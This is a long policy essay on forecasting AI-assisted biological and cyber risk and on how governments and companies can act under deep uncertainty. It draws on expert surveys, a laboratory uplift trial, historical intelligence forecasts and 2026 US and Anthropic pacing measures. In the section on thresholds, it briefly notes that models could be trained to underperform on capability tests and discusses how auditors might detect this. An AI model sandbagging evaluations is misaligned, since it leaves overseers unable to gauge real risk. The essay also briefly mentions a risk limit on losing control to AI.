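In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spend months trying to persuade each other about catastrophic risks. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the two groups did not come to agree on biological risks. By the end, the median biorisk expert gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would wipe out humanity, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%, though only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. The superforecasters had lowered their figure tenfold during the tournament, while the experts had raised theirs slightly. Yet the experts expected fewer biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, so at least one group's overall estimate was inconsistent with its estimates of how a disaster could start.

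Participants had to give one all-things-considered number, which includes a guess about every future policy and every advance in AI. Williams suggested asking for the risk under stated conditions instead. The reason is easiest to see from the rule for combining probabilities. If H is the harm and X is some ability that AI might reach, then

P(H) = P(X) × P(H | X) + P(not X) × P(H | not X)

P(H | X) is the probability of harm H given that AI has ability X. Two people may disagree about P(H) because one expects X sooner or because one thinks X is more dangerous. Asking forecasters for P(H | X) separates these disagreements, and everyone can see whether AI gains X.

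Conditional estimates also help developers interpret test results. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* points out that tests alone do not show how much the overall risk of an attack has risen. It models a scenario in which AI gives significant help with planning and adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering students who could make a virus as complex as influenza. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. These figures are very uncertain because they depend on a simple model, a few historical cases and expert opinion.

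### An epidemic in 2028

The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions in its next big study of biology, which it summarises in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It put them to 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh reposted. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

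The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The institute then described 13 results that AI might achieve in tests in early 2026 and asked for the 2028 risk in each case. The median estimate rose to 1.5% for the case in which AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of working out why an experiment went wrong.

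The two groups' results differed, though the institute calls them similar. The superforecasters' median started slightly higher, at 0.38%, and rose to only 0.7% for the virology test. When the question combined several more practical abilities, such as helping a tenth of non-experts make influenza virus, the experts' median rose to 2.3% and the superforecasters' to 3%. The superforecasters seem to have worried less than the experts about a test score, and at least as much about practical help. With only 22 superforecasters, this difference could be chance, though the later laboratory study makes it more plausible.

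#### A date missed by more than five years

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent in its survey thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another of its conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

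Part of this error arose because many respondents had evidently not noticed how good existing models had become. They could not look up those models' scores on the virology test because it came out only in April 2025. Forecasters who misjudge the starting point by several years will get the date wrong even if they are right about the pace of progress.

Someone who expects an ability after 2030, and is asked to imagine it arriving in early 2026, will reasonably infer that AI as a whole is improving much faster than expected. Their risk estimate then includes the danger from everything else that faster progress would bring, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the risk is now 1.5%. Oddly, the median expert put the risk lower, at 1.25%, if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, which is far closer to an actual weapon than a good test score is. Differences of a few tenths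 of a percentage point between scenarios probably mean very little.

Safeguards reduced that 1.25% to 0.4%, close to its starting level. This is the most encouraging result in the study. However, it assumes both that developers keep the parameters of frontier models private and stop users from getting round the safeguards, and that major economies require DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The assumption about private parameters does not hold in 2026, since open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 are only months behind the best closed ones and have weak safeguards. Screening orders would still help against someone using such a model, so the figure for present conditions is presumably between 0.4% and 1.25%.

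### The virologists and the beginners

Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial gave the institute a better chance to check its forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's predictions of the share of beginners who would complete all three core tasks, with and without AI.

| | Internet only | With AI |
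|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30), median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17), median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Chance in a small trial can't explain the forecasters' error about AI. Four of 77 people succeeded with AI, and the 95% confidence interval extends only to about 13%, below even the superforecasters' forecast of 16%. For the group without AI, the interval extends to about 15%, so the superforecasters' forecast of 8% for that group was good, while the virologists' 30% was far too high.

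The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate beginners. They expected nearly a third to succeed with the internet alone. They expected AI to add 10 percentage points, not much more than the 8 points superforecasters expected, and the smallest relative gain predicted by any group in the table. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how many ways there are to get it wrong, which is a problem for anyone who relies on experts to judge how hard their own work is.

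The ranking of the groups is less certain than the table suggests. Parry and colleagues found that none of the differences they tested was statistically significant. Still, superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst in more than 75% of the simulated samples they drew from the data. They also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists.

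#### What the result did to forecasts of an epidemic

Before the trial's results came out, the panel's median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents such as a laboratory leak, was 0.3%. The earlier study had the same figure, which is surprising because its experts had said the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, and o3 had matched them by the time of the new survey. The panels had different members, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. Many on the new panel may not have heard about o3. Or the same test result may seem more alarming as a hypothetical than as news, in which case conditional forecasts exaggerate how much people will later change their minds.

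Forecasters also disagreed widely around the median. A quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The 15 forecasters who predicted the laboratory results most accurately disagreed only somewhat less. Their median was 0.18%, with a quarter at 0.01% or less and another quarter at 0.725% or more.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters saw the results and one another's predictions. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast for an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their answers to hypothetical questions about future trials also moved closer together. Months of argument in the persuasion tournament had produced no comparable change, which is a good reason to fund more trials.

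The panel expects little change in such trials. Its median forecast is that 7% of beginners, or about five in a group of 77, would succeed with AI if Active Site repeated the study with 2026 models. For 2030, the median is 11%. The forecasters previously overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, but they may now be underestimating it, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. If 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the panel's median probability of an outbreak would rise only to 0.7%.

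### Faster on tests, slower in practice

In these two studies, forecasters underestimated how well AI would score on a test and overestimated how much it would help a person do the work. Underestimating progress on tests leads a forecaster to predict too late a date for an ability, while assuming that a high score soon becomes practical help leads them to predict too early a date for its use. A forecaster who makes both errors might get the date of use about right by luck.

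Only one large laboratory trial supports the second half of this pattern, and it used models from mid-2025. The first half has much more support. In 2022, experts in an earlier study by the institute expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. AI reached that standard in 2025. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cyber range, but two did.

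#### Todd's scorecard

In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
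| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: 80% task time horizon of 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion combined yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: a famous unsolved mathematics problem by about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026 |

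The last of these forecasts came from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Todd expected higher test scores than most people did, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gives two reasons that apply well beyond his own forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. On tests where the logarithm of the score improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so people who expect the next step to be another two points will guess far too low.

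The scorecard probably makes the forecasts look somewhat more conservative than they were. Many of the questions run to the end of 2026, and the only ones settled by October were those where AI had already passed the forecast. A forecast that is too high stays open until the deadline. Todd's own estimate of $225 billion in revenue for the leading developers by December may turn out to be too high.

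The scorecard also measures rather different things from those the security warnings are about. Mathematics scores and revenue don't show whether a novice can grow a virus or an intruder can avoid detection. The forecasters did well on the wider effects Todd looks at. Most expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. His results are therefore good evidence that forecasters have tended to predict AI abilities later than they arrived, but weak evidence that they have done the same with harms.

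Forecasters have begun to adjust. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that in the institute's survey of April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger effect than they had nine months earlier. If they have adjusted enough, moving their dates earlier to offset the old bias would correct for it twice.

### A terrorist attack by the end of 2013

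AI forecasts cover only a few years, but security officials have given dated warnings for much longer. One of the best known closely resembles the present ones. A commission that the US Congress had set up to study how to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their use by terrorists published *World at Risk* in December 2008. In the report's opening sentence (repeated in the commission's *The Clock Is Ticking*), it said that unless the world acted decisively, a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "more likely than not" somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commission (2010) restated the forecast in January 2010 and added that the weapon was more likely to be biological.

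No such attack killed large numbers of people before the deadline. Someone mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama in 2013, and those could count as biological weapons, but they were plainly not what the commission had in mind. The condition about decisive action doesn't excuse the forecast either, because the commission was still repeating it 13 months later and so can't have thought the world had done enough by then.

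A forecast of just over 50% allows almost an even chance that nothing happens, so a single miss is weak evidence against it. The better criticism is that the commission needed to explain why it expected a much higher rate of attacks than in the past. An even chance over five years implies a yearly risk of about 13%. Williams reports that when participants in the 2022 tournament looked for past biological attacks in which non-state groups killed at least 1,000 people, they generally arrived at a base rate of zero.

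The commission spent six months on the question and interviewed more than 250 officials and experts, according to Government Technology's *Report to Congress Nuclear and Biological*. But the Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained that in over 100 pages the commission never explained how it had reached the figure. Commission member Henry Sokolski also criticised the prediction, the Arms Control Association reported, although the commission described its assessment as unanimous. Nobody could therefore check the date or work out afterwards which assumption had failed, though this does not mean that the commission's advice on biological security was bad.

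### The first Soviet atomic bomb

US intelligence made the opposite mistake in the 1940s, expecting the first Soviet bomb years later than it came. Its analysts had set out their assumptions carefully and included many caveats. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article in the CIA's journal, traces the estimates.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
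| October 1946 | 1950 | 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts. The 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* had given mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date for a bomb. Analysts had thought the Soviets were five years from a bomb when they were 14 months away. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, notes that CIA analysts, still unaware of the test, repeated the 1953 date three days before President Truman announced it.

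More analysis had made the forecast worse. The first estimate was a rough range based on very little evidence, and its early end was wrong by only months. Over the next two years the analysts made their estimate more precise and moved it towards 1953, mainly because they trusted one figure for the Soviet uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys had found little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union, and the analysts believed that Western export controls would keep the supply low. They did not know about usable deposits in the Ural Mountains.

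The analysts had evidence that should have made them doubt their estimate of the Soviet Union's uranium ore. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in eastern Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for that much pure calcium was to produce uranium metal. The analysts worked out that it was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month and saw that this did not fit their ore estimate, but they kept the estimate.

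The forecasters had also based their timetable for the Soviet bomb on the American project, which ignored the advantages of going second. Soviet scientists could work from stolen and published information, had help from German specialists, and knew that a bomb could be made to work. Today's developers of open-weight models have some of the same advantages, which is one reason they can follow the leading companies within months.

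Two famous failures can't show how often security forecasts are wrong or whether they usually err on one side. But they differ in a way that fits the AI record: the CIA's date for a well-funded programme acquiring a capability was too late, while the commission's date for some unknown group using one was too early. The 1940s case is also a reason for caution about relying on any single obstacle. Tacit knowledge in biology may be as large a barrier as sceptics believe, but someone who relies on it ought to decide in advance what would count as evidence that it is being overcome, as the shipment of calcium did in the 1940s.

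### What forecasters gain from a short date

Company leaders have a financial reason to predict powerful AI soon. Pontus Wärnestål, a researcher at Halmstad University in Sweden, says in Realtid's *AI-forskaren* that a company raises its valuation by attributing enormous future value to its product. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that even independent people who warned of imminent danger gave the companies "essentially free publicity". Both explanations are plausible, but neither can be used to measure how wrong the predicted dates were.

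On a strict count, forecasters were mostly wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. It had settled five by September, and only the one about a mathematics gold medal had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders: Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI head Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year.

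This result doesn't necessarily contradict Todd's finding that leaders were only slightly too optimistic, because the two counts measure different things. The ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than usual, and five is a very small sample. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. At Google, AI was writing more than 75% of production code by autumn 2026, so Amodei's forecast was premature but not absurd. Todd estimates that someone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done fairly well. Stretching a forecast of two to three years in the same proportion gives a range of two to nine years. This is only a rough guide, because the rule may not work for longer forecasts.

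Altman has since conceded that he was wrong about how soon AI would disrupt the economy, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*. He had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, but said in August 2026 that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" because people and businesses change their habits slowly. Hanania similarly writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that the people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, but that the transformation of the world that was supposed to follow has not yet appeared.

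How reassuring this is depends on why practice lags behind ability. Slow adoption by businesses is a poor reason to expect slow adoption by attackers. An economy changes only when millions of firms do, but a few criminal groups are enough to cause a wave of break-ins, and they don't need a purchasing department's approval to use a new tool. The beginners in the laboratory, however, were willing to use AI from the first day and still could not do the work, and an attacker without training would face the same difficulty.

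Security agencies have their own reason to lean towards early dates. If an agency thinks a missed warning would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, it should warn whenever the probability is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Most of its warnings could then prove false even if it judged every probability correctly, so a long list of false alarms would not show that it was bad at forecasting. But readers should not take its warnings as statements of what will probably happen.

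But forecasters who lean towards early dates can still predict a danger too late. In July 1949 a State Department official circulated the latest estimate of when the Soviets could have an atomic bomb. His note explained that military planners used these estimates and, because they "place a premium on being safe", assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. The earliest feasible date in the estimate was mid-1950, but the Soviets tested a bomb eight weeks after he sent the note.

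## Acting on a short forecast when the odds are unknown

A government deciding today whether to prepare for an AI-assisted epidemic has no agreed probability, since forecasters' estimates for 2028 differ by a factor of 200 or more. Economists and policy analysts have studied such decisions for a century, and they start by asking how much anyone knows about the odds.

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people know the probabilities, either from the structure of the situation, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases. In Knight's example, a champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty, there is no set of similar cases to count, so any probability is a judgement. The first AI-assisted biological attack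 clearly falls under uncertainty. AI-assisted break-ins are becoming more like risk because insurers can count them, although last year's rate may not predict next year's well.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND took the idea further in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They described deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on the model that connects actions to outcomes, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. The dispute over AI misuse involves all three. People disagree about whether an AI model's high score on a virology test means a beginner could do the work with its help. Even if they agreed on that and on the odds, they could disagree about how many delayed medicines to accept for a small cut in the risk of catastrophe.

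RAND's method for these cases is called robust decision making. Lempert and colleagues start with several candidate policies and run each one through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without first deciding which are likely. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails, change the policy to cover them, and test it again. They prefer a policy that does tolerably well in most futures to one that best suits a single forecast, which is what an ordinary analysis looks for. They usually compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future would have done.

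Zvi Mowshowitz applies a similar test informally in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A plan fails this test if it needs more time than a very fast 2027 would leave, or if it counts on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback.

### A countermeasure that takes three years

A small example with invented numbers shows what is at stake. A government can pay C for a countermeasure that takes three years to build. With probability p, the danger arrives early, which here means just as the countermeasure would be ready. It would then cause a loss L, and the countermeasure would prevent a share e of that loss. If the danger doesn't arrive early, assume for now that the money is wasted. Starting today has a certain cost of C and an expected benefit of p × e × L, so it pays if

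p > C / (eL)

Suppose the countermeasure costs $2 billion (C), the potential loss is $100 billion (L), and the countermeasure would prevent 40% of that loss (e). It would then prevent $40 billion of losses, so the break-even probability is 5%. Someone who gives the short forecast only one chance in ten of being right should still start. But the answer depends just as much on e. If the countermeasure prevented only 4% of the loss, p would have to be above 50% to justify starting.

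Waiting a year might be better still, because research could show whether the danger is coming. But the countermeasure would then be ready a year late. If all the harm comes at once, a late countermeasure is useless and waiting gains nothing. If the harm is instead spread evenly over five years, a year's delay loses a fifth of the benefit, so the countermeasure prevents $32 billion of harm instead of $40 billion.

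If the research settles the question, the government spends the $2 billion only when the danger is real. In billions of dollars, waiting is worth p × (32 − 2), or 30p, while starting now is worth 40p − 2. Starting now wins only if p is above 20%. In general, if a year's delay loses a share k of the benefit, and a late countermeasure is still worth building, the break-even point is

p > C / (keL + C)

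Research is rarely that conclusive. Suppose a study gives a warning 80% of the time when the danger is coming and 10% of the time when it isn't. The break-even point then falls from 20% to about 11%, because the government learns less from the year it loses. Even that accuracy may be too optimistic for biology. Active Site's laboratory trial took more than a year and could easily have missed a doubling in beginners' odds of success.

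The first *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared or too late to do anything. The dilemma is worst when AI capabilities improve suddenly, because the evidence then appears at almost the same time as the danger.

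The *International AI Safety Report* update of October 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that several developers responded to this uncertainty by adding safeguards as a precaution. That is sensible for a filter, which a company can loosen within days if it proves unnecessary. The case for acting early is weaker for a factory, because the money already spent can't be recovered if construction stops partway.

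### When p is only a range

Suppose advisers will say only that p is between 2% and 30%. The break-even point of 5% lies inside that range, so the first formula could justify either starting or doing nothing. The table gives the expected gain in billions of dollars from four policies, assuming that the harm is spread over five years and that research settles the question within a year. Under the last policy, the government spends $0.2 billion of the $2 billion now, on designs, permits and supplier contracts. This keeps the project on schedule, and the government pays the rest only if the research confirms the danger.

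| Policy | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Start now | −1.2 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0.6 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| Pay for the first stage, then decide | 0.6 | 3.6 | 11.3 | less than 0.1 |

Paying for the first stage is best or almost best at every probability, so the government can choose it without settling the argument about p. This result depends on a tenth of the money saving a whole year, which will be true of some projects and false of others. It also depends on the government learning something from the research during that year. Otherwise, it has to decide about the other $1.8 billion knowing no more than before.

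If a government averages over the range to calculate expected values, its decision can depend on which reasonable average it uses. If every value of p from 2% to 30% is equally likely, the average is 16%. If each doubling of p is equally likely, a natural choice when experts disagree by large factors, the average is about 10%. The break-even point with the imperfect study described above was 11%, so the first average favours starting now and the second favours waiting.

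Comparing policies by their largest regret also has a problem, because the ranking can depend on which scenarios are included. Without the last row of the table, waiting has a smaller largest regret than starting now ($1.0 billion against $1.8 billion). With that row, starting now has the smaller one, even though neither policy has changed. Someone can therefore steer the result by adding an extreme scenario. For this reason, robust decision making is better for finding the conditions in which a policy fails than for choosing between policies.

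### How long preparation takes

The most common argument for acting now is that preparation is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in Tolkien's novels who needs a whole day to say hello. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and were not yet asking for a slowdown. Fist and Khan, writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, make a similar case in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommending "low-regret" steps now that would have little downside if the danger proves overblown. All of them in effect recommend the approach in the last row of the table.

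The argument from lead times is much stronger for physical and technical work, such as replacing a widely used cipher or building vaccine capacity, than for rules, which governments can write quickly when they want to. The White House took about two months over its framework for testing AI models in 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a slowdown, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could require companies to slow down today with very little set-up, although preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

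A very short forecast can also weaken the case for a slow project. If the danger in the example arrived after one year instead of three, the countermeasure would come too late for the first two of the five years of harm. It would prevent $24 billion of harm, and the break-even probability would rise from 5% to about 8%. People who believe the shortest forecasts should therefore put more of their money into partial measures that are ready within months.

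### Commitments that wait for a trigger

Another way to avoid arguing about dates is to agree now on what to do when models reach a capability threshold. If no model ever reaches it, the commitment imposes almost no burden. Amodei's November proposals include a version of this. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as calling for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match.

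The trigger has to come early enough for the response to be ready in time. If new safeguards take six months to install and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, models will be able to do tasks about 2.4 times as long by the time the safeguards work, so the trigger would have to be set at about 40% of the dangerous level. For a countermeasure that takes three years, it would have to be set at about one two-hundredth of that level, or one twenty-third if the doubling time is 8 months. A threshold that low would also catch harmless models. Thresholds therefore work well for quick responses, such as withholding a release or tightening filters, but poorly for deciding when to begin slow ones.

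Late detection makes this worse, since tests with small computing budgets can miss an ability for about a year. A company could also train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch such training by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and checking whether its scores jump.

#### Vague and abandoned thresholds

Governments have already set thresholds and then dropped them. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces the American thresholds based on computing. President Biden's executive order on AI covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added a framework limiting exports of advanced chips and model parameters. Within four months, after a change of administration, the department announced it would rescind the framework, calling it a burden on industry and diplomacy.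 In December 2025 the government allowed the chip maker Nvidia to sell powerful chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

Gupta and Reddie argue that this was easy because nobody had defined the harm that the limits were meant to prevent. Officials never had to show that the danger had shrunk, so the debate turned to trade. The change of president might explain much of the reversal by itself, but it seems right that a threshold has few defenders once it becomes expensive if nobody has defined the danger it is meant to prevent.

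Their replacement definition isn't obviously easier to apply. It would include a system's immediate ability to cause "physical, digital, or psychological harm" or to give one side an advantage in conflict, which covers almost any military software. They also cite very small AI models that the Ukrainian army runs on cheap hardware to argue that weapons don't need frontier computing. That is a fair criticism of export rules, but it has little bearing on whether a beginner could use a frontier model to make a virus.

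Company commitments have similar weaknesses. In August 2026, Anthropic changed how it defines its threshold for novel weapons. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, says an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, which made it "a pledge that never has to be kept". Abandoning a threshold can do more harm than never having one, because a government that relied on it may have put off its own preparations and can't recover the lost time.

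The most ambitious proposal would replace capability thresholds with a limit on risk. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the chance of disaster, and the government would stop any company that exceeded the limit. The AI Futures Project considers this the ideal system if officials run it well. Its illustrative limit is about a 1% chance per company per month of permanently losing control to AI, whereas US aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But the estimates would be subjective, companies would press the assessors to lower them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

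### Defences worth having anyway

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would prefer not to base policy on dates or odds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They also argue that probability estimates for AI catastrophes have no sound basis. They recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can absorb it and recover. Their examples include early warning systems, help for defenders who want to use AI, and protection for whistleblowers.

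If the countermeasure in the cost example also has benefits worth B that don't depend on AI, the break-even probability falls to (C − B) / (eL). If B is $1.5 billion of the $2 billion cost, starting now pays at any p above 1.25%, and if B is $2 billion, the forecast doesn't matter. Many cyber defences have such benefits, because installing updates and retiring old systems also protects against ordinary criminals. In biology, systems that detect new pathogens early would also be useful in a natural pandemic.

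Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they think such policies would make society more fragile. Open-weight models follow closed ones quickly, which partly supports their view. If restrictions delay access by only months, something else has to protect people after that. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly, and attackers may adopt it faster. If so, the measures they recommend would still be useful but might come too late.

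When a measure is worthwhile on any timeline, people can also use that as an excuse to set no deadline for it. Software maintainers have known for years that they should fix flaws faster, yet the backlog of unfixed flaws found by AI keeps growing. Some harms are also hard to absorb. Good hospitals reduce deaths in an epidemic, but they might not reduce them much if a pathogen spread widely before anyone noticed.

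### Who gains from the alarm

Gupta and Reddie explain that the objection that alarm serves the largest companies applies even if no one acts in bad faith. A large company can afford secure facilities and staff to deal with evaluators, but a small laboratory or university group often can't. When a rule depends on assets that a few firms control, those firms also influence what evidence the government sees.

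This objection is about costs, so the formula can include it in C. If a rule costs $2 billion to run but also causes $6 billion of harm through weaker competition and delayed research, C is $8 billion and the break-even probability rises from 5% to 20%. The added harm makes a heavy rule harder to justify on a weak forecast, though it doesn't make the danger less likely.

Amodei's proposals only partly fit the charge of self-interest. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go beyond a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. But The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he also wants tighter controls on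 chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, which would hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. He might want these measures for security reasons and still profit from them.

### The order of June 2026

The US government's main decision of the year combined two of these approaches. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of it consists of defensive steps that would be worth taking even if the short forecasts were wrong. Agencies had 30 days to prioritise protecting federal systems and to set up a clearinghouse in which government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Officials were also to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

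The rest of the order sets up the classified threshold for cyber abilities and the 30 days of government access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed the threshold. The government gets this access before a developer releases such a model to any other trusted partner, and developers may work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order bars the use of these provisions to create a licensing requirement. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

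Thirty days is enough to test a model and warn a few operators, but not to repair much software. It does add to the months before an open-weight model catches up, and defenders can use the model during that time. The larger gap is that the threshold covers only cyber abilities. The order creates no equivalent test for biology, even though the 2023 warning was mainly about it.

The framework was due within 60 days. On 3 August the White House announced that it was final but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still not public in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Hiding the test questions makes sense because developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them, but the case for hiding the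 threshold is weaker. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that the government has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

De Mooy accepts that reviewing these models before release is reasonable, but she worries that without published criteria and deadlines, the outcome will depend on a company's relations with the White House. She reports that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in the two months before the framework was due, so the government already had a compulsory tool alongside the voluntary one. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute similarly feared that officials could use the choice of trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

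Secrecy has another drawback for a decision under deep uncertainty, because a hospital or a software company can't plan around a trigger it can't see, and outsiders won't be able to check afterwards whether the government set it too high. In late September, six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement with the president, on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

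### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, moving the start from November to January. In the passage reprinted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says the delay is mainly meant to improve protection of the model's parameters and its alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

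The same essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of frontier development generally. Under the speed limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

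*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these steps. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

| Step | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
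|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later | None given |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later (60-day wait) |

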